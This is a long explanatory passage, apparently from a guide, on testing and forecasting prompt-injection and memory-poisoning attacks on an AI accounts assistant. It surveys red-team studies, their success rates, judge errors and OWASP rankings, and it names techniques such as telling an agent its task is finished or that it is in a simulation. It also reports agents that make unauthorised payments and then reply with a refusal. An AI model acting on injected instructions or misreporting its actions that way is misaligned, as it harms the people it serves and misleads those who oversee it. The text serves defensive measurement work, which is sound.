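The complete rate is necessary because multiplying the rates of steps tested separately can give the wrong result. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this error for retrieval. When they put attack text directly into the memory store, the agent retrieved it 93.1% of the time. When the text first went through the system that writes memories, which may summarise or reword it, the figure fell to 77.9%. Improving one step can also worsen another. Changes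 that made the text easier to retrieve reduced the rate of storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. If the office plants notes by hand to test its clerks, it should use notes that the assistant has written in other campaigns.

Forecasters who borrow published rates also have to check how each paper defines them. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the "attack success rate" is the rate at which an attack gets its instruction into memory, and the "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored instructions that later influence the agent's behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues use "retrieval rate" for an earlier stage, when the memory reaches the model, whether or not it affects behaviour. Rates for different stages can differ widely. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports an average of 98% for storage and 60% for activation.

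### Recording predictions before the test

People who know a result tend to believe they expected it. For this reason, *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and test plans before they run the tests. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. The paper adds that AI research venues don't require preregistration.

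*Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents lose safeguards, is a thorough example of fixing predictions before testing. Before each round of experiments, the researchers froze their predictions and analysis code and computed a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 9 held in part, 49 failed and 6 could not be scored. The researchers knew their system well and had designed the experiments themselves, so an accounts office forecasting attacks on a product it bought should probably expect to do worse.

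The record should also specify how to score awkward cases. Suppose the assistant crashes in 20 of 100 campaigns and the attack succeeds in 48 of the other 80. The success rate is 60% if the office drops the crashes and 48% if it counts them as failures. Someone who picks the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the forecast counts as correct. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to treat refused or malformed responses and, if a language model does the scoring, fixing its version and instructions.

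It also asks them to disclose earlier trials. If the office arrived at 0.60 after watching the red team practise, the forecast partly repeats a result the office had already seen. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) discloses that exploratory tests had informed its registered hypotheses, which made the later results a weaker test of them. The surest protection is to make the prediction before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models that came out later. The office could likewise register its predictions whenever its supplier announces a new model.

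*Reproducibility* acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful. A more serious objection for red teams is that good attackers change their plans as they go. The record should therefore fix the attacker's access, the budget and the scoring, but leave the red team free to choose everything else within those limits, including the wording of the emails. If the plan has to change, the team can report the change. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of methods for detecting prompt injection, reports five deviations from its plan, along with later additions.

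The person who makes the forecast shouldn't also run the test. A tester who has predicted a 60% success rate has a reason to stop trying once the rate gets there, or to keep refining the attack until it does. The red team needs every line of the written prediction except the last, the probability, which the office can withhold until the results are in. If one engineer does all the security work in a small company, leaving a dated copy of the forecasts with an outside party is a reasonable substitute. STREAM gives full credit only to reports that state whether anyone recorded the interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

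### Room for attacks nobody predicted

A test built entirely from the threat model can't find threats that the model left out. Published lists of threats help, but they are incomplete too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agents. The best framework, from OWASP, gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of them, so a team that relied on it would get little help with about 67 threats. The list of 193 also includes only threats that people had already identified.

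The office should therefore reserve part of the red team's time, perhaps six days out of thirty, for attacks that aren't on its list. No source establishes the right share, and each reserved day makes the estimates for the six predicted attacks less precise. These days should probably go to someone who hasn't seen the list, since people who have read it tend to look for similar attacks.

This work provides what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". It produces examples of failures without trying to measure how common they are. If the free search finds a new way to divert a payment, the office knows that the attack is possible but doesn't yet have a success rate for it. The office shouldn't add the attack to the campaigns that test attack A's 0.60.

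### Checking coverage

Before testing starts, the office can compare its threats with its planned tests. Coverage is the share of the attacks and routes in the threat model that the tests exercise. A first draft of the plan might look like this:

| Attack | Inbox test, one session | Payment test, four weeks with clerks | Website test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Memory poisoning | Partial (storage only) | Yes | No |
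| B. Injected email | Yes | No | No |
| C. Malicious plugin | No | No | No |
| D. Misleading the approver | No | Partial (only payments based on poisoned notes) | No |
| E. Hidden web text | No | No | Yes |
| F. Disclosure | Yes | No | No |

The row for C has no tests, which is easy to miss in a plan that lists tests instead of threats. The office can still add a harmless test plugin that behaves as a malicious one would. D needs its own test, which is awkward to arrange. The office can reset the assistant after each campaign, but clerks who have caught a bad payment will check the next one more carefully.

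A threat marked "yes" in such a table may still have untested variants. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar scale for its own tests and reports that they represent 11 of 25 OWASP threat categories and partly cover three. There, a category counts as represented if the tests include at least one attack of that kind, however many variants they leave out. Attack A could reach the assistant through an email, a supplier's website or an invoice that the plugin reads. If the payment test uses only email, it covers one of these three routes.

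### Which threats researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues carried out this kind of check on published research. They searched scholarly databases for work from 2022 to 2026, selected 66 studies of security threats specific to agents, and derived 32 threat families from them. They then found 22 studies that had carried out a concrete attack on an agent, described the target and the attacker in enough detail, and released some of their material, such as code or attack prompts.

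The review gives no count of how many of the 32 families those 22 studies demonstrated, so it has no overall coverage figure. Most of the tests concern prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Human oversight, attacks that persist from one session to another, long-running attacks and failures of the wider system received less attention.

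Other reviews found similar gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reported in April 2026 that none of ten agent-security benchmarks (standard sets of tests) covered attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant. AgentLAB, one of the newer benchmarks that Baek and colleagues examined, has started to close that gap by planting a memory in one phase and exploiting it in a later one. Of 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), nine were mainly about multi-agent systems.

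Baek and colleagues caution that the gaps they found describe the studies they selected, not all research. Their requirement for public material probably contributes to those gaps. Companies seldom release the code behind tests of their own products, so the review can easily miss what they learned. For example, Microsoft's findings on human approval fall in an area where the review found few studies.

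Thin coverage is also hard to interpret on its own. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 78 papers by the stage at which the attacked agent failed. The agent failed while reasoning in 54 of them and while reviewing its own work in none. Perhaps the review stage is hard to attack, or perhaps nobody has tried. The accounts office would face the same uncertainty if it left attack C out of its tests. The tests would neither confirm nor refute its forecast of 0.20, and the $80,000 expected loss would still be a guess.

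## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The office has forecast that memory poisoning (attack A) will divert a payment in 60 of 100 campaigns. To check this, it needs a success rate that counts the same thing, but a red team's logs usually support several rates. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Excluding duplicates, they submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues instead divide the successes by all of the roughly 272,000 attempts, which gives 3.2%.

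### From attempts to campaigns

The rate per campaign is different again, because an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its assistant resists 98% of attacks, even though a fraudster who tried 100 times would usually succeed.

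The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. Suppose an assistant is immune to injected instructions in 90% of its tasks and has a 20% chance of following them in the rest. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds only about 10% of the time, because repeating the attack doesn't help on tasks where the assistant is immune.

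Some scenarios in the competition were probably much harder to breach than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, they would have breached about 80% of the scenarios, but they breached 13, or 35%. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

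Attempts in a real campaign also affect one another. A fraudster learns from the assistant's replies, which raises the chance of success, but a fifth odd email about bank details may alert a clerk. The office should run whole campaigns and count how many succeed, because any estimate based on the success rate per email depends on assumptions the office can't check.

How much safer one model looks than another can depend on the measure, as two models from the competition show:

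| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt, all scenarios | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes per attempt, agents using tools such as email | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Successes per attempt, agents operating a screen | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Scenarios breached at least once | 35% | 100% |
| Successes when replaying attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but only about three times as vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios breached. The per-attempt rate roughly describes the chances of a fraudster who sends one email and moves on, while the share of scenarios breached is a better guide for one who keeps writing until something works.

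Success rates also varied by type of agent. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate for coding agents is due more to how the organisers built the scenarios than to the agents themselves.

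### When two rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing success rates is meaningful when two conditions both hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities that the rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate validly measures its probability. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

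They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta. The study concluded that the first method was more effective because it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for the second. But the first method sampled eight responses to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising of these 392 responses for judging. The second method got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The comparison would have been fairer if the second method had also been given 392 tries.

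Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with different settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but with 49 responses it rose as the temperature increased. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

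They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may account for much of the jailbreaking methods' success.

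This suggests an easy check for the accounts office. If the red team reports success with an elaborate sequence of ten emails, it should also report the result of sending a plain fraudulent email ten times.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker sends prewritten attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target responds. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents against both. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that had been trained with a published defence called SecOPD. An adaptive program that rewrote its injections based on the agent's behaviour, up to 248 times per task, succeeded on 30% of tasks. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with another defence, Meta-SecAlign, the success rate was 0.8% with fixed attacks and 12.5% with adaptive ones.

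The fixed attacks were tried once on each of 420 tasks, whereas the adaptive ones were tried about 250 times on each of 40 selected tasks. The increase therefore combines the effects of adapting, trying more often and attacking different targets. A tester could separate these effects by running 248 unadapted attacks on each of the same 40 tasks. Even without that test, 0.5% would clearly have been a poor forecast of how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

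The 30% success rate may be too low for a well-equipped attacker, because the program used a small language model to write its attacks and had no instructions aimed at the particular defence. He et al. note that researchers also use "adaptive" for attackers who know how a defence works, even if they revise nothing during the attack. Anyone reporting that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" should specify which kind.

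Some test sets are built with an adaptive attacker but then used as fixed attacks. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built copies of more than 50 common services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and an automated attacker. The attacker chooses where to place its instructions (for example, in a message, a tool description or a packaged "skill" that the agent loads), runs the attack, checks the result and tries again. Chen and colleagues used it to assemble 3,876 red-team tasks, then ran them on several widely used agents. Attacks succeeded about 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. Third-party attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit.

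The automated attacker had refined these attacks against a stand-in agent, and human reviewers had checked their quality, so Claude Code's 25% is the share of already promising attacks that also worked on Claude Code. An attacker who adapted to Claude Code itself might do better, and an ordinary criminal without such a collection would probably do worse. The rate is also an average over very different services. Agents were easier to attack through email, chat and calendars than through payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. The office's assistant both reads email and prepares payments, so neither result alone is a good guide to it.

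### The bare model and the whole agent

Companies usually buy a whole agent, but many published tests attack only the language model inside it or leave out some of the protections around it. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run alongside their models, so the results measure the models' own resistance. A product with its filters on might resist more attacks.

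In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked the same model on its own and inside an agent system. They chose 38 harmful requests that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused when asked directly. A second language model then reworded each request over four rounds, and 15 of the 38 (39%) succeeded. Next, they inserted those 15 prompts at 29 points in the work of a sales assistant made of six cooperating agents, all running on GPT-OSS-20B. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages and 40% of the time as tool output, which is closer to how an indirect injection reaches an agent.

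The 39% covers all 38 requests, while the 57% covers only prompts that had already succeeded against the bare model, so the higher figure doesn't show that the agent was more vulnerable. When those prompts were inserted into the agent, they failed more than 40% of the time. But the agent also had weaknesses of its own. When Wicaksono and colleagues reworded attacks inside the agent, some succeeded on requests that had failed in every round against the bare model.

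A test of the bare model can therefore overstate the success rate of some attacks and understate that of others, so no fixed correction will convert its results into rates for the assistant. Success rates at individual points in the assistant's work ranged from 13% to 87%. The experiment was small, used one model, and measured whether the model produced harmful text, so it gives little indication of how the two rates would differ for fraudulent payments.

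### Deciding what counts as a success

The competition mostly used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. Dropping the requirement to hide the attack would have nearly doubled the rate. The office's own criterion for attack A is an approved payment to the attacker's account, whatever the agent's reply says.

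Chen and colleagues also had their judges inspect the simulated services, for instance to see whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. Agents built with the OpenAI and Google kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal, so their replies alone would have made the attacks look as if they had failed.

Where the judge is a language model, its mistakes change the measured rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

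measured rate = (share of successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

A judge can make one of two equally vulnerable agents look safer even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each agent, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it identifies 90% of successes on the first agent and counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 60%. If it identifies 76% of successes on the second and counts 16% of failures as successes, it will report 46%. This happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often labelled a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

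A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge recognises all of them but also counts 2% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of about 3%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be errors. Someone should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each agent and each kind of attack. When successes are rare, it's worth checking every reported success.

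### How much a small test can show

Suppose the office can afford only 20 campaigns for one of its attacks, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If it were 14%, the red team would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. This makes 14% the one-sided 95% upper bound. After n campaigns without a success, the bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

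For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, so the office would need about 300 campaigns without a success to lower it to 1%.

If one of the 20 campaigns succeeds, the observed rate is 5%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 0.1% to 25%. That interval includes both of the office's forecasts, 20% for the malicious plugin and 10% for misleading the approver, so one success in 20 wouldn't contradict either. For Wicaksono and colleagues' 15 successes out of 38, the interval is roughly 24% to 57%.

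These calculations assume that the campaigns are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If the red team sends the same email in all 20 campaigns, the office learns a lot about that email but very little about fraudsters in general. The bound also applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. If a junior tester limited to ten emails fails 20 times, an expert's chance of success could still be higher than 14%.

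The same problem affects very large tests. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents using tools. That interval is calculated as if tens of thousands of attempts were independent, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they reused what worked. The interval describes this competition well, but it's much too narrow to forecast how another group of attackers would do.

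An attack that succeeds once may not succeed again. The organisers judged each attack only once, and when they later replayed successful attacks against the same models, many failed. The office should repeat any successful campaign several times before treating the attack as reliable.

### Transfer from one model to another

Red teams often develop attacks on one model and use them on another, and it is unclear what a failure then shows. Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran the competition, studied this with the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

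CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the less robust models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though attacks developed on GPT-5 and Grok 4 occasionally did.

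If the office's red team saves money by developing its attack emails on a small open model, and the emails then fail against the real assistant, that is weak evidence that the assistant is secure. An email that succeeds against the assistant would be informative whichever model the team used to develop it.

Replayed attacks can also make newer models look more secure than they are. Only 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro resists those attacks better, but no participant had tried to adapt an attack to it. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August.

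### Counting techniques as well as successes

A red team can report thousands of successful attacks but have found very few distinct methods. Dziemian and colleagues identified a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

He and colleagues studied how such repetition affects defence. They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write prompt injections, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection of attacks, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that were not used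 in training either copy. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They say this is because both tools tend to find a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and then reuse it in different words. The tools have features that encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

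To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. They then scored how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this score stopped improving early, even as the number of successful attacks kept growing. He and colleagues also built a third tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks, the most of the three, and attacks succeeded against the copy trained on them on only 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage if its attacks use varied techniques.

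The final test had only 40 tasks, so the evidence for the main result is weaker than it might seem from the thousands of attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that He and colleagues chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for 19 and 11 out of 40 overlap, at about 32% to 64% and 15% to 44%.

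He and colleagues made the same comparison in three other settings, changing the model, the training method or both. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks gave in on 11, 8 and 5 tasks, and the other copy on 10, 6 and 6. PISmith's collection therefore produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but nearly all of the difference comes from the first. They don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause. Nobody has checked the language model's grading of techniques against human judgment.

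Even without that experiment, there would be reason to count techniques, because attacks with the same success rate can need different defences. Suppose attack A succeeds in 60 of the office's 100 campaigns, as forecast, and in 55 of those 60 the fraudster claims that the supplier's bank has merged with another. The office could stop most of those emails with one rule about bank mergers. If the 60 successes had instead used a dozen unrelated stories, that rule would hardly help, and the office would need a defence that works whatever the story, such as phoning the supplier before changing any bank details.

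The number of techniques depends on how finely someone divides them. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into nearly 1,000 groups, then reduced these to 27 strategies, and the average attempt combined about four. The office should decide before the test what counts as the same technique. It might, for example, count two emails as one technique if they give the assistant the same reason to trust the new account number. The red team can then report, say, 60 successes in 100 campaigns using six techniques, and note when each technique first appeared. If the last 40 campaigns produced no new technique, the red team may have found most of the techniques there are, or it may have started repeating the same ones, as PISmith seems to have done. A second team that hasn't seen the first team's emails could help the office tell which.

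## Comparing the predictions with the results

The office's red team now runs 20 campaigns for each of the six attacks. The results, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Attack | Predicted chance | Successes in 20 campaigns | Predicted expected loss ($ thousands) | Observed expected loss ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Memory poisoning | 0.60 | 1 | 300 | 25 |
| B. Injected email | 0.50 | 9 | 100 | 90 |
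| C. Malicious plugin | 0.20 | 6 | 80 | 120 |
| D. Misleading the approver | 0.10 | 12 | 50 | 300 |
| E. Hidden web text | 0.30 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| F. Disclosure | 0.80 | 19 | 8 | 9.5 |

The observed expected loss is the share of campaigns that succeeded multiplied by the office's original estimate of the loss. Attack D succeeded in 12 of 20 campaigns, or 60%, so its observed expected loss is 60% of $500,000, or $300,000. Only the success rate comes from the test, so the loss estimates are as uncertain as they were before.

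The office overestimated the losses from A by $275,000 and underestimated those from D by $250,000. These errors nearly cancel out, so the predicted total of $568,000 is close to the observed total of $564,500. Comparing only the totals would therefore make the threat model look almost perfect.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula for n items is:

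correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The office ranked the attacks A, B, C, D, E, F by expected loss, and their order in the results was D, C, B, A, E, F. A fell three places and D rose three, so each adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences. B and C swapped places and add 1 each, while E and F did not move. The sum is 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120 ÷ 210, or 0.43.

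The office ranked the four most costly attacks in exactly the reverse of their actual order, so the correlation for those four alone is −1. The overall correlation suggests moderate agreement, but it is positive only because the office correctly put E and F at the bottom, and those are the attacks it would spend least on anyway.

The two rankings also use the same loss figures, which makes them agree more than the accuracy of the forecasts justifies. F's loss is only $10,000, so F would rank below E in the results whenever E succeeded in more than 10% of campaigns, even if F always succeeded. To remove this effect, the office can rank the attacks by chance of success alone. The predicted order is F, A, B, E, C, D and the observed order is F, D, B, C, E, A. The correlation drops to 0.03, so the office's ranking by chance of success was almost unrelated to the results.

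If the office had made no forecasts and had assumed that every attack was equally likely to succeed, it would have ranked the attacks by loss, with A and D tied for first, then C, B, E and F. That ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with the observed expected losses (tied attacks share the average of their places). The office would therefore have ranked the attacks better without its estimates of success.

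A rank correlation does not reflect the size of the gaps between items. D's observed expected loss is $180,000 more than C's, and E's is $10,500 more than F's, but each gap counts as one place. The correlation also does not account for uncertainty in the results. For example, B and C would have kept their predicted order if the red team had succeeded with C in four campaigns instead of six.

### The Brier score

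The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how accurate the forecast probabilities are. The office records each campaign as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, subtracts its forecast probability from that number, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all campaigns. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The office gave A a 0.60 chance, so each success adds (1 − 0.60)², or 0.16, and each failure adds 0.60², or 0.36. One success and 19 failures average 0.35. The scores for the six attacks are:

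| Attack | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The office's average score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about the attacks would have got by putting 50% on every campaign. That person's score would have been the same whatever happened, because 0.5² is the same for a success and a failure.

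No forecaster could realistically have scored 0, since campaigns under the same conditions turn out differently. Someone who had forecast exactly the observed success rate for every attack would still have scored 0.159. The other 0.100 comes from poor calibration, the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. A and D account for more than nine tenths of this gap. The other four forecasts average about 0.18, which is clearly better than guessing. Describing the forecasts as "slightly worse than guessing" is therefore misleading, because four were reasonable and two were very bad.

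The Brier score also does not account for the size of financial losses. If the office had forecast 0.30 for F instead of 0.80, its score would have risen from 0.258 to 0.325, a large change for a mistake that would have altered F's expected loss by only $5,000.

### Overlap at the top

Top-k overlap counts how many of the k attacks ranked highest in the threat model are also among the k highest in the results. This measure is the closest to the office's decision, because an office that can afford defences against two attacks needs to know whether it would have picked the two that ranked highest in the results.

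The office ranked A and B highest, but D and C had the highest observed expected loss. D and C account for 74% of the $564,500 total, while A and B account for $115,000, or about 20%.

The overlap depends heavily on k. With k = 3, it is two out of three. With k = 4, it is complete, even though the results rank the four attacks in the reverse of the predicted order. The office should therefore set k before the test, based on how many defences it can pay for. A near miss also lowers top-k overlap as much as a large one. If C had had two fewer successes, B would have ranked second in the results, and the overlap for k = 2 would have been one out of two.

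### How much six attacks can establish

If the office had picked its top two attacks at random, it would have had a 40% chance of missing both of the observed top two. If it had ranked all six at random, it would have had about a 21% chance of a correlation of 0.43 or higher with the observed order. With six attacks, a correlation must be at least 0.83 to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The office's 0.43 is therefore poor evidence that its threat model was good, and the 0.03 and the zero overlap are poor evidence that the office is generally bad at ranking attacks.

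Running more campaigns would make each attack's success rate more precise, but the correlation would still compare only six attacks. The office would need more attacks; with 20, a correlation of 0.43 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The evidence on individual forecasts is much stronger. If A really had a 60% chance of success, 20 campaigns would produce one success or none in only about one of every three million tests. If D really had a 10% chance, 12 or more successes would be rarer still. Both forecasts were wrong under the conditions of the test. The other four forecasts are within sampling error of the results, but very different forecasts would be too. For C, for example, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 54%.

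The office therefore learns more from comparing the forecasts with the results attack by attack than from any of the three summary measures. The summary measures are more useful for comparing several threat models, or one team's forecasts over several years.

None of the three measures tests the office's assumption that attackers are equally likely to try each attack, but records of real incidents can provide some evidence about it.

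### OWASP's vote and its incident data

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which ranks security risks in software that uses language models. In earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. This time the project also compared the vote with records of past incidents. The accounts office needs the same kind of check on a smaller scale.

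According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built programs to read and sort them, and 6,639 had enough detail. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the incident data 25%. The project's leaders chose this split because they didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of practitioners.

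The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. In the project's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which experts and incidents agree most clearly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also says this, but describes sensitive information disclosure, in second place, as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. Perhaps they gave disclosure the same place, while both moved excessive agency up the list.

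The voters' ranking and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that seems credible. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it moved up from ninth place to seventh. The project's leaders argue that this risk has grown because software increasingly acts on what a model writes. If the accounts assistant misreads an account number on a genuine invoice and the clerk approves the payment, the company may lose as much as it would to a fraudster. None of the office's six attacks covers this kind of error, because it involves no attacker.

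Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation, a "defense effect" in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean examples reach a public database.

This explanation is plausible, but incident counts can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few attackers tried prompt injection, or if a database filed a successful injection under its result, such as a data leak. The low count doesn't mean the attack has stopped working, because it succeeded against every model in the red-team competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. But participants attacked the models without the vendors' extra filters, so the competition doesn't show how much those filters reduce real incidents.

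OWASP also can't have averaged each risk's two ranks, with a 75% weight for the vote and 25% for the incident data. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have ranked above prompt injection. OWASP may have averaged scores instead. A team copying the method would have to decide whether to average scores or ranks, because the choice can change which risk comes first.

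Like any ranking, the list doesn't show how large each risk is. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it was no safer than before and fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

Patel also said that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. But much of the incident data comes from vulnerability databases, which list known flaws whether or not anyone has used them to cause harm.

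### The list for agents

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, fits the accounts assistant better than its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The LLM list's leaders limit it to models that are a component inside an application. They refer readers to the agentic list when a model has tools and lasting memory and can trigger events.

OWASP (2025) describes the agentic list as peer-reviewed and developed with more than 100 experts, and does not mention any weighting by incidents. The list covers most of the office's concerns. Memory poisoning (A) and compromised suppliers (C) have their own entries. The injected email (B) and the hidden web text (E) come under "agent goal hijack", and misleading the approver (D) comes under the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Disclosure (F) fits better on the other list, as "hidden context exposure".

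The agent ranking, which is the more relevant one to the office, therefore rests on expert judgment, while OWASP's list for language models has been partly checked against incidents. OWASP may have had too little incident data to check the agent ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the language model list, told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year in three with enough incident data to influence even that list, and agents with tools and memory have been in wide use for less time than language models.

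### The Agent Incident Registry

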